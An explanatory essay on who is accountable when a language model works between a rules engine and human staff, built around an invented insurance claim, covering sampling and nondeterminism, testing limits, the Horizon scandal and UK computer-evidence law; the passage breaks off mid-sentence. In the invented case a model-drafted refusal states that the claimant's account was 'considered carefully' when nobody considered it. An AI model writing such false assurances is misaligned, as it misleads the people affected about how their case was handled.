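# Accountability when language models work between fixed rules and human judgement

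## Rules, language models and people in one workflow

Organisations that decide large numbers of similar cases, such as insurers, banks and benefits offices, commonly split the work between software and staff. The software applies fixed rules to the routine part, and people handle what the rules leave open. Generative language models are now used in this work too. They produce text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from large amounts of text. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability, describes their use in hospitals, courtrooms and banks and at public-service desks.

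A mixed workflow is a process in which rule-bound software, a language model and people all contribute to one outcome. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists thirteen ways to couple models with rules. When the outcome is wrong, someone has to explain and correct it. Who that is and what explanation they can give depend on what the software, the model and the people each did.

### An invented claims desk

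A hypothetical travel insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. A claimant writes a letter in her own words, and a language model extracts the facts the insurer needs, including the date she notified it of her loss. A rules engine, software that applies the policy's written conditions, uses those facts to decide whether to pay. The model then drafts the decision letter, and one of five handlers signs it. Each handler signs about 2,000 letters a month, which leaves about five minutes per letter over 21 eight-hour working days.

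One claimant wrote that she had notified the insurer on the 12th, but the model recorded the 21st. The policy's deadline fell between the two dates, so the rules engine applied the deadline correctly to the wrong date and refused the claim. The model turned the refusal into a clear and courteous letter, a handler signed it, and the insurer sent it.

### The three contributors compared

The insurer's engine is a rule-bound component, meaning software for which somebody has written down in advance every permitted output and the rules that produce it. This is also called "bounded automation". The engine accepts a short list of fields and returns "pay" or "refuse", always giving the same result for the same values. An investigator can later ask for the values and the rule, and use them to work out the refusal again on paper. In the invented claim, this would quickly lead the investigator to the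 21st.

The list of fields also limits which facts the system can consider. Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives the example of a student who applies for a loan without a credit history. The lender may well have a favourable offer for students, but if its software has no field for student status, the applicant cannot get that fact considered. People still exercise judgement in such a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) draws on work by Bovens and Zouridis on automated public administration, where software issues speeding fines and decides on benefits. Discretion there has moved from the official at the counter to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into decision trees. They decide in advance how all cases will be handled, so they can be asked for reasons, although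 the person refused will rarely meet them.

A handler or a loan adviser can consider information that nobody listed in advance. Goetze's student can mention her studies, and the adviser can take them into account. The adviser may also be prejudiced or mistaken, and Goetze does not claim that people decide better than software. The difference is that an applicant can ask the adviser for reasons and, if the applicant finds them poor, take the matter to a supervisor or a regulator, who can correct the decision and punish misconduct.

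The language model accepts almost anything a person can write, including the rambling letters that the engine could not process. It returns prose, or fields filled in from prose, and no rule determines the answer. The insurer has no specification for this step, meaning a written statement of the required output for every permitted input, and could hardly write one that covered every letter a traveller might send. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare the model with a database, which returns nothing when it holds no matching record. A language model always returns something, even when it lacks the knowledge that the question requires. They acknowledge that models do hedge and decline, but object that the tone of an answer doesn't reliably show whether anything supports it.

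Here too, the insurer can keep the claimant's letter, the instructions it gave the model, the extracted fields and the version number for later examination. These records show that the 12th became the 21st, but the model followed no rule that could explain the change, and asking it about the change only produces more text from the same process. The evidence also goes out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers, the organisations that supply models or the systems around them, keep updating their products after release, so a regulator may inspect a different system from the one that runs the following week.

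A single scale from fixed rules to human judgement, with language models in between, may be good enough for deciding how much work to hand over, but it is a poor guide to accountability because the properties that matter there do not rise and fall together. The middle position seems natural because a model accepts cases that no rule foresaw, as a person does, yet runs as software. Scales of autonomy encourage this picture. For example, *Beyond Automation* (Lin, 2025) proposes "Level 1.5 autonomy", a design principle under which people keep the authority to evaluate while the machine does part of the work.

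| | Rules engine | Language model | Handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a case that nobody foresaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs as software, at high volume | Yes | Yes | No |
| A written rule fixes the answer | Yes | No | In part |
| Can owe an explanation and bear the consequences | No | No | Yes |

The model isn't halfway between the rules engine and the handler in any row, because it doesn't give the insurer even a weaker form of the engine's guarantee or of the handler's answerability. A manager who thinks of the model as a slightly looser rules engine or a slightly junior handler will expect a safeguard that doesn't exist.

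Philosophers have argued about the last row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most agree that present computers are not moral agents in a sense that would make them morally responsible. One reason critics give is that a computer cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. This applies to both the engine and the model. However, the people who wrote the engine's rule chose it and can defend it, while nobody at the insurer or the provider chose the 21st.

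### Accountability and its neighbours

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration who studied European Union institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must tell the forum what it did, and explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

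The consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens insists that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often lack the power to impose a penalty but still obtain redress. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. An insurer that published a full description of its claims system would be transparent, but no one would yet have questioned it.

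Suppose the claimant in the invented case complains to an ombudsman. The insurer is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. A proper account would cover her letter, the extracted date, the deadline rule and whatever the handler checked before signing. The ombudsman might judge that the refusal was wrong, and the consequence might be that the insurer pays. Neither the engine nor the model can be the actor, though records of their work form most of the evidence.

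A much-repeated line from IBM in 1979 makes a similar point, that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Goetze traces the line to a presentation slide, and Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, to a training manual. On Bovens's definition, the premise is true of the systems described here, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. It implies only that some person or organisation must be the accountable actor for every decision, which leaves open how much of the work software may do.

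Responsibility is a broader idea than accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most analyses share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. Someone who meets all three is responsible but not accountable if no forum ever calls her to account. Conversely, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that accountable actors may include people who did not directly cause the harm. They may be designated because of their position in the hierarchy, their ability to explain what happened or their wealth.

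Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. An archived Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that people frequently confuse it with responsibility, and that attention to who must pay distracts from other useful questions. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the accountable party, who steps forward to answer, from the liable party, who steps forward to compensate. Under strict liability, the law can require payment without proof of faulty conduct. The invented insurer could meet its liability by paying the claim, plus a sum for the trouble, and close the file without anyone finding out or explaining how the date changed.

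Oversight is the control that people exercise when they monitor, correct or stop a system. Bovens regards accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, directives and financial incentives also control conduct, but they do not require anyone to explain themselves to a forum. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead count oversight as one of five dimensions of accountability. Bovens's narrower usage is clearer for the claims desk. The handler is a reviewer who checks the model's output before it takes effect, an arrangement practitioners call "human in the loop". Her check is oversight, but she is accountable for it only if someone can later ask her what she checked and act on her answer.

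### The problem before language models

Such problems predate generative models. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that delegate consequential tasks to computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined all four for machine learning. They trace the barriers to how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, and argue that the barriers are not necessarily inherent in software.

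Nissenbaum calls one barrier to accountability "many hands". A classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers build on components that others have already trained.

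At the claims desk, anyone can find the mistake by comparing two dates. It is harder to settle who should have prevented it. The provider trained the model, somebody at the insurer chose to rely on its reading of dates, a manager decided that five handlers were enough, and one of the five signed. Bovens writes that the forum can avoid this difficulty by holding the organisation to account as a single actor, without sorting out who did what. This gives the claimant someone to hold responsible. But Bovens considers it morally more adequate to judge each individual by his or her actual contribution, and then the firm still has to settle who should have prevented the mistake.

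A second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that nobody answers for. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible because error is part of a statistical method. They imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, whose developers can describe each missed tumour as falling within the expected rate. Suppose the insurer's model misreads one date in a thousand. If each claim depends on one date, that affects ten claims a month, and the insurer could truthfully report that the model performs as promised. That report would not answer the woman who wrote "the 12th". Somebody decided that the error rate was tolerable and that dates needed no second check, and that decision can be questioned like any other.

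Nissenbaum also objected to using the computer as a scapegoat. She compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is part of the cause but has no intentions. "The system misread your letter" likewise gives a true cause but leaves out who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues add that a manufacturer can instead blame the human user, which matters more for mixed workflows. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature. At the claims desk, the handler is the obvious person to blame because their name is on the refusal, though they had about five minutes to read it.

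The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for harm. Cooper and colleagues report that some suppliers also refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. The hypothetical insurer is a deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's system in its own work. It may therefore owe the claimant an explanation of a step that its provider will not let it inspect.

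## How a language model produces an answer, and why it cannot be tested like a rule

The hypothetical insurer cannot look inside its provider's model to see how the 12th became the 21st. It can still describe the step in general terms, because generative language models share a basic procedure for producing text.

### From prompt to chosen token

The insurer's software sends the model a prompt made up of an instruction to give the date the claimant reported her loss, followed by her letter. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The model is a very large collection of numbers set during training. A long series of multiplications and additions combines these numbers with the prompt's tokens to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the token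 would be a likely continuation, given the patterns in the training text.

Scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in this form for token i with score y:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

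N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model is about to write the day of the month, and only three tokens have scores worth considering: 2 for "12", 1 for "21" and 0 for "20". At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores.

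| Token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 2 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| "21" | 1 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| "20" | 0 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1 it would write "12" about two times in three and "21" about one time in four. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

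The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the extended text to choose the next one, until it chooses a token that marks the end. The claimant's letter affects the date only through the scores, and no separate step compares the finished date with what she wrote.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

On this account, a model at temperature zero should be as repeatable as the rules engine. Atil and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed (the starting value that makes a computer's random draws repeatable) and ran each set ten times. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15 per cent between runs.

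The instability depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of navigation questions, but for only half of college mathematics questions. No mathematics question produced the same wording all ten times. Longer answers were also less stable. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because the models ran on other companies' machines. But when they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, without the techniques that hosts use to save time, its results repeated.

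*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding and server load. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

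Given exactly the same set of requests, a server produces exactly the same results. For this reason, Thinking Machines reject the common explanation that results vary because the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The result of a single request can vary because servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The hypothetical insurer could send the same letter on a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday and receive two different dates, although nobody had changed the letter, the instruction or the model.

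Most such differences are too small to affect the answer. They matter when two tokens have almost equal scores, because they can reverse the order of the two, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from a different text. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

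The remedy slows the server down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a standard server handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. Customers also can't apply the remedy to a model that someone else hosts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can also change with the number and version of the provider's graphics processors. It finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow over a long chain of written intermediate steps. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a test of software that removes personal details from medical notes, notes that a cloud service may route identical requests to different hardware, and that the service it used offered no way to set a seed.

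*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probabilities behind each token, instead of the finished text, for four models small enough to run on a single processor. The probabilities shifted noticeably between runs when they lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all when they were close to 0 or 1. A date should therefore come out the same whatever the load on the server if the letter states it plainly, but might not if the letter is muddled. Fu and colleagues suggest that a user may be able to estimate this risk from the probabilities in a single run, which would take less computation than running every letter ten times.

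A model's total score can look steadier than its individual answers. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. That is reassuring to someone comparing products, but a claimant cares about one answer, and the total can stay stable while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes a task closer to claims work, extracting named items from documents about drug manufacture. Two runs on one document at temperature zero found 83 and 86 items. Two runs are too few to measure how often results differ, but they show that temperature zero does not guarantee identical results.

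Repeatability varies between models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, found that two small models gave perfectly consistent output at temperature zero, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5 per cent of cases. A deployer therefore has to measure repeatability for its own model and host.

Some current models do not let users set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, and the service ignores any value a customer sends. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-5-mini accepted nothing below 1.0. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, had to leave the setting out of its requests to some reasoning models because of similar restrictions. A procurement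 rule that requires temperature zero is therefore impossible to follow for some current products, and it would not secure repeatability for many of the rest.

### Four properties behind the word "deterministic"

In engineering, a deterministic process gives the same output for the same input. Regulators of medicines manufacturing use determinism as a test for AI. The word describes only repeatability, though a manager who hears it from a supplier may take it as a promise that the system works properly. The claims desk also needs answers that stay consistent when the input is reworded, conform to a specification and are correct.

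Repeatability concerns identical inputs, but claimants describe the same events in different words. The insurer therefore also needs the model to return the same date for "I rang you on the 12th" and "on the 12th I gave you a call". The evidence on this stability under rewording conflicts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid terms of real contracts from models and had the models predict them. They report that differently trained models kept returning the same answer under various prompts. A footnote in their paper cites Jonathan Choi, who argues that models' legal judgements are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. The two findings concern different tasks, and neither concerns insurance letters. An insurer can test stability on its own letters by rewording a few hundred of them without changing the facts and comparing the extracted fields.

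Conformity means that the output meets requirements somebody wrote down beforehand. The insurer has no complete specification for reading letters, but it can write a partial one for the form of the result, such as requiring a date in year-month-day format that is not in the future. A validator, which is a rule-bound check on the output, can enforce this. Some providers build part of this checking into the product. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes settings for output that fits a schema, which is a list of permitted fields and the type of value each may hold. A schema can ensure that the date field contains a date, but not that it is the date in the letter.

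In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) base their method for controlling models on whether a result meets set conditions, rather than on whether two runs give identical text, which they consider the wrong starting point. Before a run, the people in charge of the process decide which properties of the result the later steps will use and which conditions those properties must meet. Two results count as equivalent if they match in those properties. For the claims desk, two results with the same date, policy number and amount would be equivalent even if the wording around them differed. A check at the end admits a result only if it meets the conditions, and until then it remains a working draft with no effect on the official record.

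This focuses testing on differences that matter, since a synonym harms nobody at the insurer. But Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that several different results may meet the conditions, so another run may produce a different acceptable answer. They treat this as a question of robustness and suggest comparing several runs, or adding human review where the stakes are high. Their example is software development, where tests can run the code and check its behaviour. The conditions at the claims desk are weaker. The 12th and the 21st are both valid dates in the past, so either would pass.

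An output is correct only if it agrees with the facts, in this case the letter. Someone or something has to go back and read the letter to establish that, so checking the output's form is not enough.

A model can be perfectly repeatable and have none of the other three properties. Suppose the insurer runs its model at temperature zero on its own servers, using the arithmetic that Thinking Machines developed, and sends it the claimant's letter 1,000 times. Each time the model returns "around the 21st". The output doesn't conform, because the rules engine can't accept that phrase. The model isn't stable either, because it returns "the 12th" when a handler moves the date to the beginning of the sentence. The original answer is also wrong, since the correct day is the 12th. If the scores in the three-token example were 2 for "21" and 1 for "12", sampling at temperature 1 would produce the right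 day about one time in four, whereas temperature zero would produce the wrong day every time.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) tested models on judging how far one party should trust another. Lower temperatures made the output more consistent across five repeated runs, but showed no clear correlation with accuracy. Answers can also vary and all be correct, as with the Feynman answers "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

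### Thirty-two cases and a sample of letters

The engine and the model differ most when the insurer has to show, before anything goes wrong, that a step works. Suppose one of the engine's rules pays a claim if five conditions hold: the policy was in force, the loss happened in a covered country, the claimant reported it in time, she attached a receipt, and the amount is below the limit. Each condition is true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. A tester can write down the right answer for each case, run all 32, and compare the rule's results with those answers. If they all match, the tester has shown that the rule works in every possible case.

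Larger systems are harder to test because twenty yes/no conditions give more than a million cases. A computer can run through them quickly, but nobody will write out a million expected answers by hand. The written rule shows which conditions affect each other, so the tester can divide it into parts and test each part completely. It also shows where the limits are, so for a 30-day deadline she needs to test the 30th and 31st days but can skip most of the others.

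The model has too many possible inputs to test them all. A letter of 200 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10 to the power of 800 forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than an insurer could try. No rule lets a few letters stand in for the rest, because the model may read one correctly and misread another that a person would consider equivalent. Atil and colleagues point out that unit tests, which check that a piece of software returns an expected value, are also of limited use to developers if that value can change by itself.

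The remaining option is sampling. The insurer runs letters for which it knows the right date through the model and counts the errors. If it tries 300 letters and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let p be the probability that the model misreads a letter. It reads one letter correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent letters with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

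$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms on both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and the right-hand side is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. At 10,000 claims a month, a model that passed every test could still misread about 100 of them. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

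To lower the bound to one error in 1,000, or ten claims a month, the insurer needs 3,000 tests without a mistake. If a handler takes five minutes to read each letter and note the right answer, that is 250 hours of work, or about a month and a half for one person. A model that misreads one letter in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of getting through a smaller test of 300 letters without a mistake, so the insurer would probably see no sign of the ten wrong dates it can expect each month.

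*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) shows how little a small sample may support. It ranked eight model variants by how consistently they repeated their results, then tested the ranking in the same way and found that the full ranking did not hold up. The paper notes that readers of such comparisons remember the sorted list, which is the part the sample size supports least. Its section on correctness adds that reproducible results are not necessarily valid.

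The rule of three also assumes that the test letters are independent draws from the same population as the live ones, which the calculation can't verify. Running one letter 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent trials. Tidy letters written by the insurer's own staff don't represent the live population if real claimants send photographs of handwriting or mix up the dates of three phone calls. The experiment by Arbel and Hoffman suggests how much accuracy can vary with the type of case. The models they tested were nearly perfect at recovering hidden contract terms that were commercially normal, but were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. A test using only normal contracts would not have revealed the lower accuracy. At the claims desk, the unusual letters are likely to include many of the disputes.

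The assumption can also fail over time. When the provider replaces the model, the 300 tests describe a product that the insurer no longer uses, and strictly speaking the insurer has no tests of the new one. In a well-known early case described in *PromptResponse* (2026), GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. Asking for a fixed version by name helps, but according to *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, the provider's updates may change results even when the name stays the same.

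Behaviour can also change when a provider announces a new version. Anthropic's documentation lists several differences between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that appear without any change to the customer's code. One is a lower default for the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

The insurer can keep its 300 letters and run them again after every update it hears about, or every week in case it misses one. This would reveal a collapse on the scale of GPT-4's at once, but a smaller decline might not show up. If an update raised the error rate from one letter in 1,000 to one in 200, the number of misread claims would rise from about ten a month to about 50, yet the new version would still have a 22 per cent chance of reading all 300 letters correctly. The rules engine changes only when somebody edits it, and the tester can then repeat all 32 cases.

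### Rules and people fail too

None of this is enough reason to remove the model from the claims desk, because someone or something has to read the letters and the alternatives also make mistakes.

A rules engine can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose the policy allows 30 days for reporting a loss, but an employee typed 20 into the engine. It will refuse every claimant who reports between the 21st and the 30th day until someone notices. All 32 tests will still pass if the tester took the expected answers from the engine's settings instead of the policy. Missing rules do similar damage, as with the student whose status had no field in the lender's software. The engine also can't read letters, so without a model a person would have to type in the date, and people transpose digits too.

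A fair test of a model has to allow for disagreement between people. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break down Italian tax-court judgments into the legal questions they decide, and had two experts with doctorates in tax law do the same for 50 of the judgments. Both experts annotated 20 of these under double-blind conditions and split the other 30 between them. The 20 shared judgments allowed the researchers to measure how far the experts agreed with each other, as well as how far the model agreed with them. If two experts often differ over what a judgment decides, a model's disagreement with one of them is weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

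Those two experts had written their guidelines together. Handlers with five minutes per letter and no shared guidelines would probably agree less often. A handler may also read the same letter differently on a Friday afternoon than on a Monday morning. Arbel and Hoffman note that models don't suffer from exhaustion, boredom or motivated thinking.

Arbel and Hoffman found the models more accurate than human readers. They took real contracts, removed a negotiated term, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. They knew what each contract had said, so they could mark the answers right or wrong, which is rarely possible in disputes about meaning. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice as often as expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59 per cent. The models reached 88 per cent, and they continued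 to do well when Arbel and Hoffman extended the test to more than 100 other contracts. On unusual terms the models fell to about 60 per cent, but they still did better than every human group.

The 88 per cent doesn't carry over to the claims desk, because predicting a missing clause is a different skill from copying a date out of a letter. The need for a human baseline does carry over. An error rate of 1 per cent should be compared with that of the handler who would otherwise read the letter. It sounds alarming beside an engine that passed all 32 of its tests, but the engine would not have been used to read the letter.

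The insurer could make that comparison by giving its 300 letters to both the model and handlers working at their normal speed. If the handlers misread 12 dates and the model none, the insurer would have good reason to prefer the model for this step, at least for letters like those it tested. It should also check which letters were misread. Five handlers have different habits, so their mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas a single model that misreads one way of writing dates will do so for many of the claimants who use it.

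How often the whole workflow fails also depends on the steps around the model, so a test of reading alone doesn't measure it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, found critical failures in 72 per cent of social-science research runs when a model worked unconstrained, and in 16 per cent when the same model worked with fixed code for the calculations and people who approved three of the decisions.

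## Why fluent text is taken for a computed result or an expert's opinion

A wrong date does less damage if a reader doubts it. At the hypothetical claims desk, the handler reads the refusal letter before signing it, and the claimant reads it when it arrives. Suppose the letter contains these sentences: "Our records show that you notified us on the 21st, six days after the deadline. We have considered your account carefully and regret that we cannot pay."

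The model generated "21st" because those tokens had the highest scores, without looking up the date, and its reply said that somebody had considered the claimant's account when nobody had. She may still conclude that a computer looked up the date and that a person who understands travel claims weighed what she wrote.

The two mistakes lead her to ask for different things. If she thinks the date was looked up, she asks the insurer to check its records again, and the insurer finds the 21st there because the model entered it. If she thinks a careful employee wrote the letter, she asks for that employee's reasons and receives either more text from the model or a defence from a handler who didn't write it.

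### Text taken for a computed result

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that output is accurate and impartial because a machine produced it. This rule works well for a pocket calculator but badly for a language model, which may have produced its answer without calculating or looking anything up.

A precise figure such as "the 21st" or "£412.60" encourages readers to assume that it was calculated, because people who estimate tend to round. A language model produces digits in the same way as any other tokens, so it can write "£412.60" as easily as "about £400".

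Citations also lead readers to assume that someone or something consulted the source, such as clause 7.3 of a policy. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) warn against "decorative citations", which look transparent but don't let a reader inspect how a claim relates to its source.

The insurer's letterhead and reference number add the authority of an institution. Cabitza and Colombo use "algorithmic authority" for the credibility a text gains from the system that produced it, the institution around it or its competent style, when nobody has adequately inspected the grounds for believing it. A passenger who relied on the chatbot on Air Canada's website had no obvious reason to think its answers were less official than the site's other pages.

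In a mixed workflow, the reader's assumption is also partly right. The rules engine compared the 21st with the deadline, and "six days" is the correct difference. Some products connect a model to databases or calculators, so a figure may have come from one of those. The claimant can't tell which parts of the sentence were computed or looked up, because the model writes them all in the same prose.

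#### Horizon and the presumption about computers

Trust in computer output can do great harm even when the software is conventional. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls in branch accounts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The software turned out to be faulty, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

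People who believe a computed result assume that a computation took place and that it was correct. Horizon did compute its shortfalls, but the results were false. The fact that a computer had produced the figures was a poor substitute for the tests and records of the software that the courts needed. With a language model, the first assumption may also be false, because the model may not have computed the fact it states.

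In English criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer's statement to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement's contents. The Law Commission, an official adviser on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

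Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Once a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on its output must prove that it worked. But the defendant first needs evidence about a system that the other side may control. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that its Horizon software was at fault.

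In a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government accepted that Horizon had shown the presumption that computers work correctly to be flawed. Its consultation ran from January to April 2025. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to software-generated evidence, including AI output, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

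Members of the House of Lords pressed for a quicker change. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti introduced an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). It would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence, according to the law-reform organisation JUSTICE (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In March she brought a redrafted version, which the Conservative peer Lord Keen supported, citing the Post Office scandal and the growing use of AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

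During the March debate, a peer relayed a minister's account of stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of the systems, and India has a statutory process for authentication. The peer added that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped functioning.

Another minister, Lord Stockwood, described work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. On 25 March the Commons rejected seven of the Lords' amendments to the Bill, as the MP Valerie Vaz (2026) records in *Victims and Courts Bill*. It is unclear what happened to the proposal on computer evidence. By September the ministry had still not published a response to its consultation.

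Neither the presumption nor the rule it replaced fits a language model well, because both depend on whether the computer was operating properly. The insurer's model had not malfunctioned when it changed the 12th to the 21st. The insurer could prove that the software had calculated its scores and chosen a token as designed, but that would not show whether the date was correct. Probable Futures, in a submission to the consultation, also calls both rules outdated for systems whose outputs rest on probabilities.

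The risk is growing in criminal cases, as police in England prepare to use AI to sort and summarise digital material. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, warns that flawed outputs may come to seem "neutral and unchallengeable". A claimant in a travel insurance dispute would face a similar practical difficulty, because only the insurer's records could show where the date had changed. A reform limited to criminal evidence would not cover that dispute.

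### Text taken for an expert's opinion

Other features of the letter suggest that a person wrote it. "We have considered" implies that somebody did the considering, a stated reason implies that the writer used it to reach the conclusion, and a confident tone implies that the writer knows the subject. The reader infers that someone competent vouches for the text and could defend it.

Such inferences often work with human authors. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, gather psychological research on them. People tend to judge a statement more accurate when it is easy to process, even if an experimenter has made it easy artificially. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later study, participants believed a highly confident eyewitness more readily than a cautious one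 who described the same accident. They began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience, which a claimant who receives one letter from her insurer does not get.

The reasons a model gives can also mislead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked a model a question and then, in a separate request, asked it to explain its answer. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the answer that the carts then have the same velocity.

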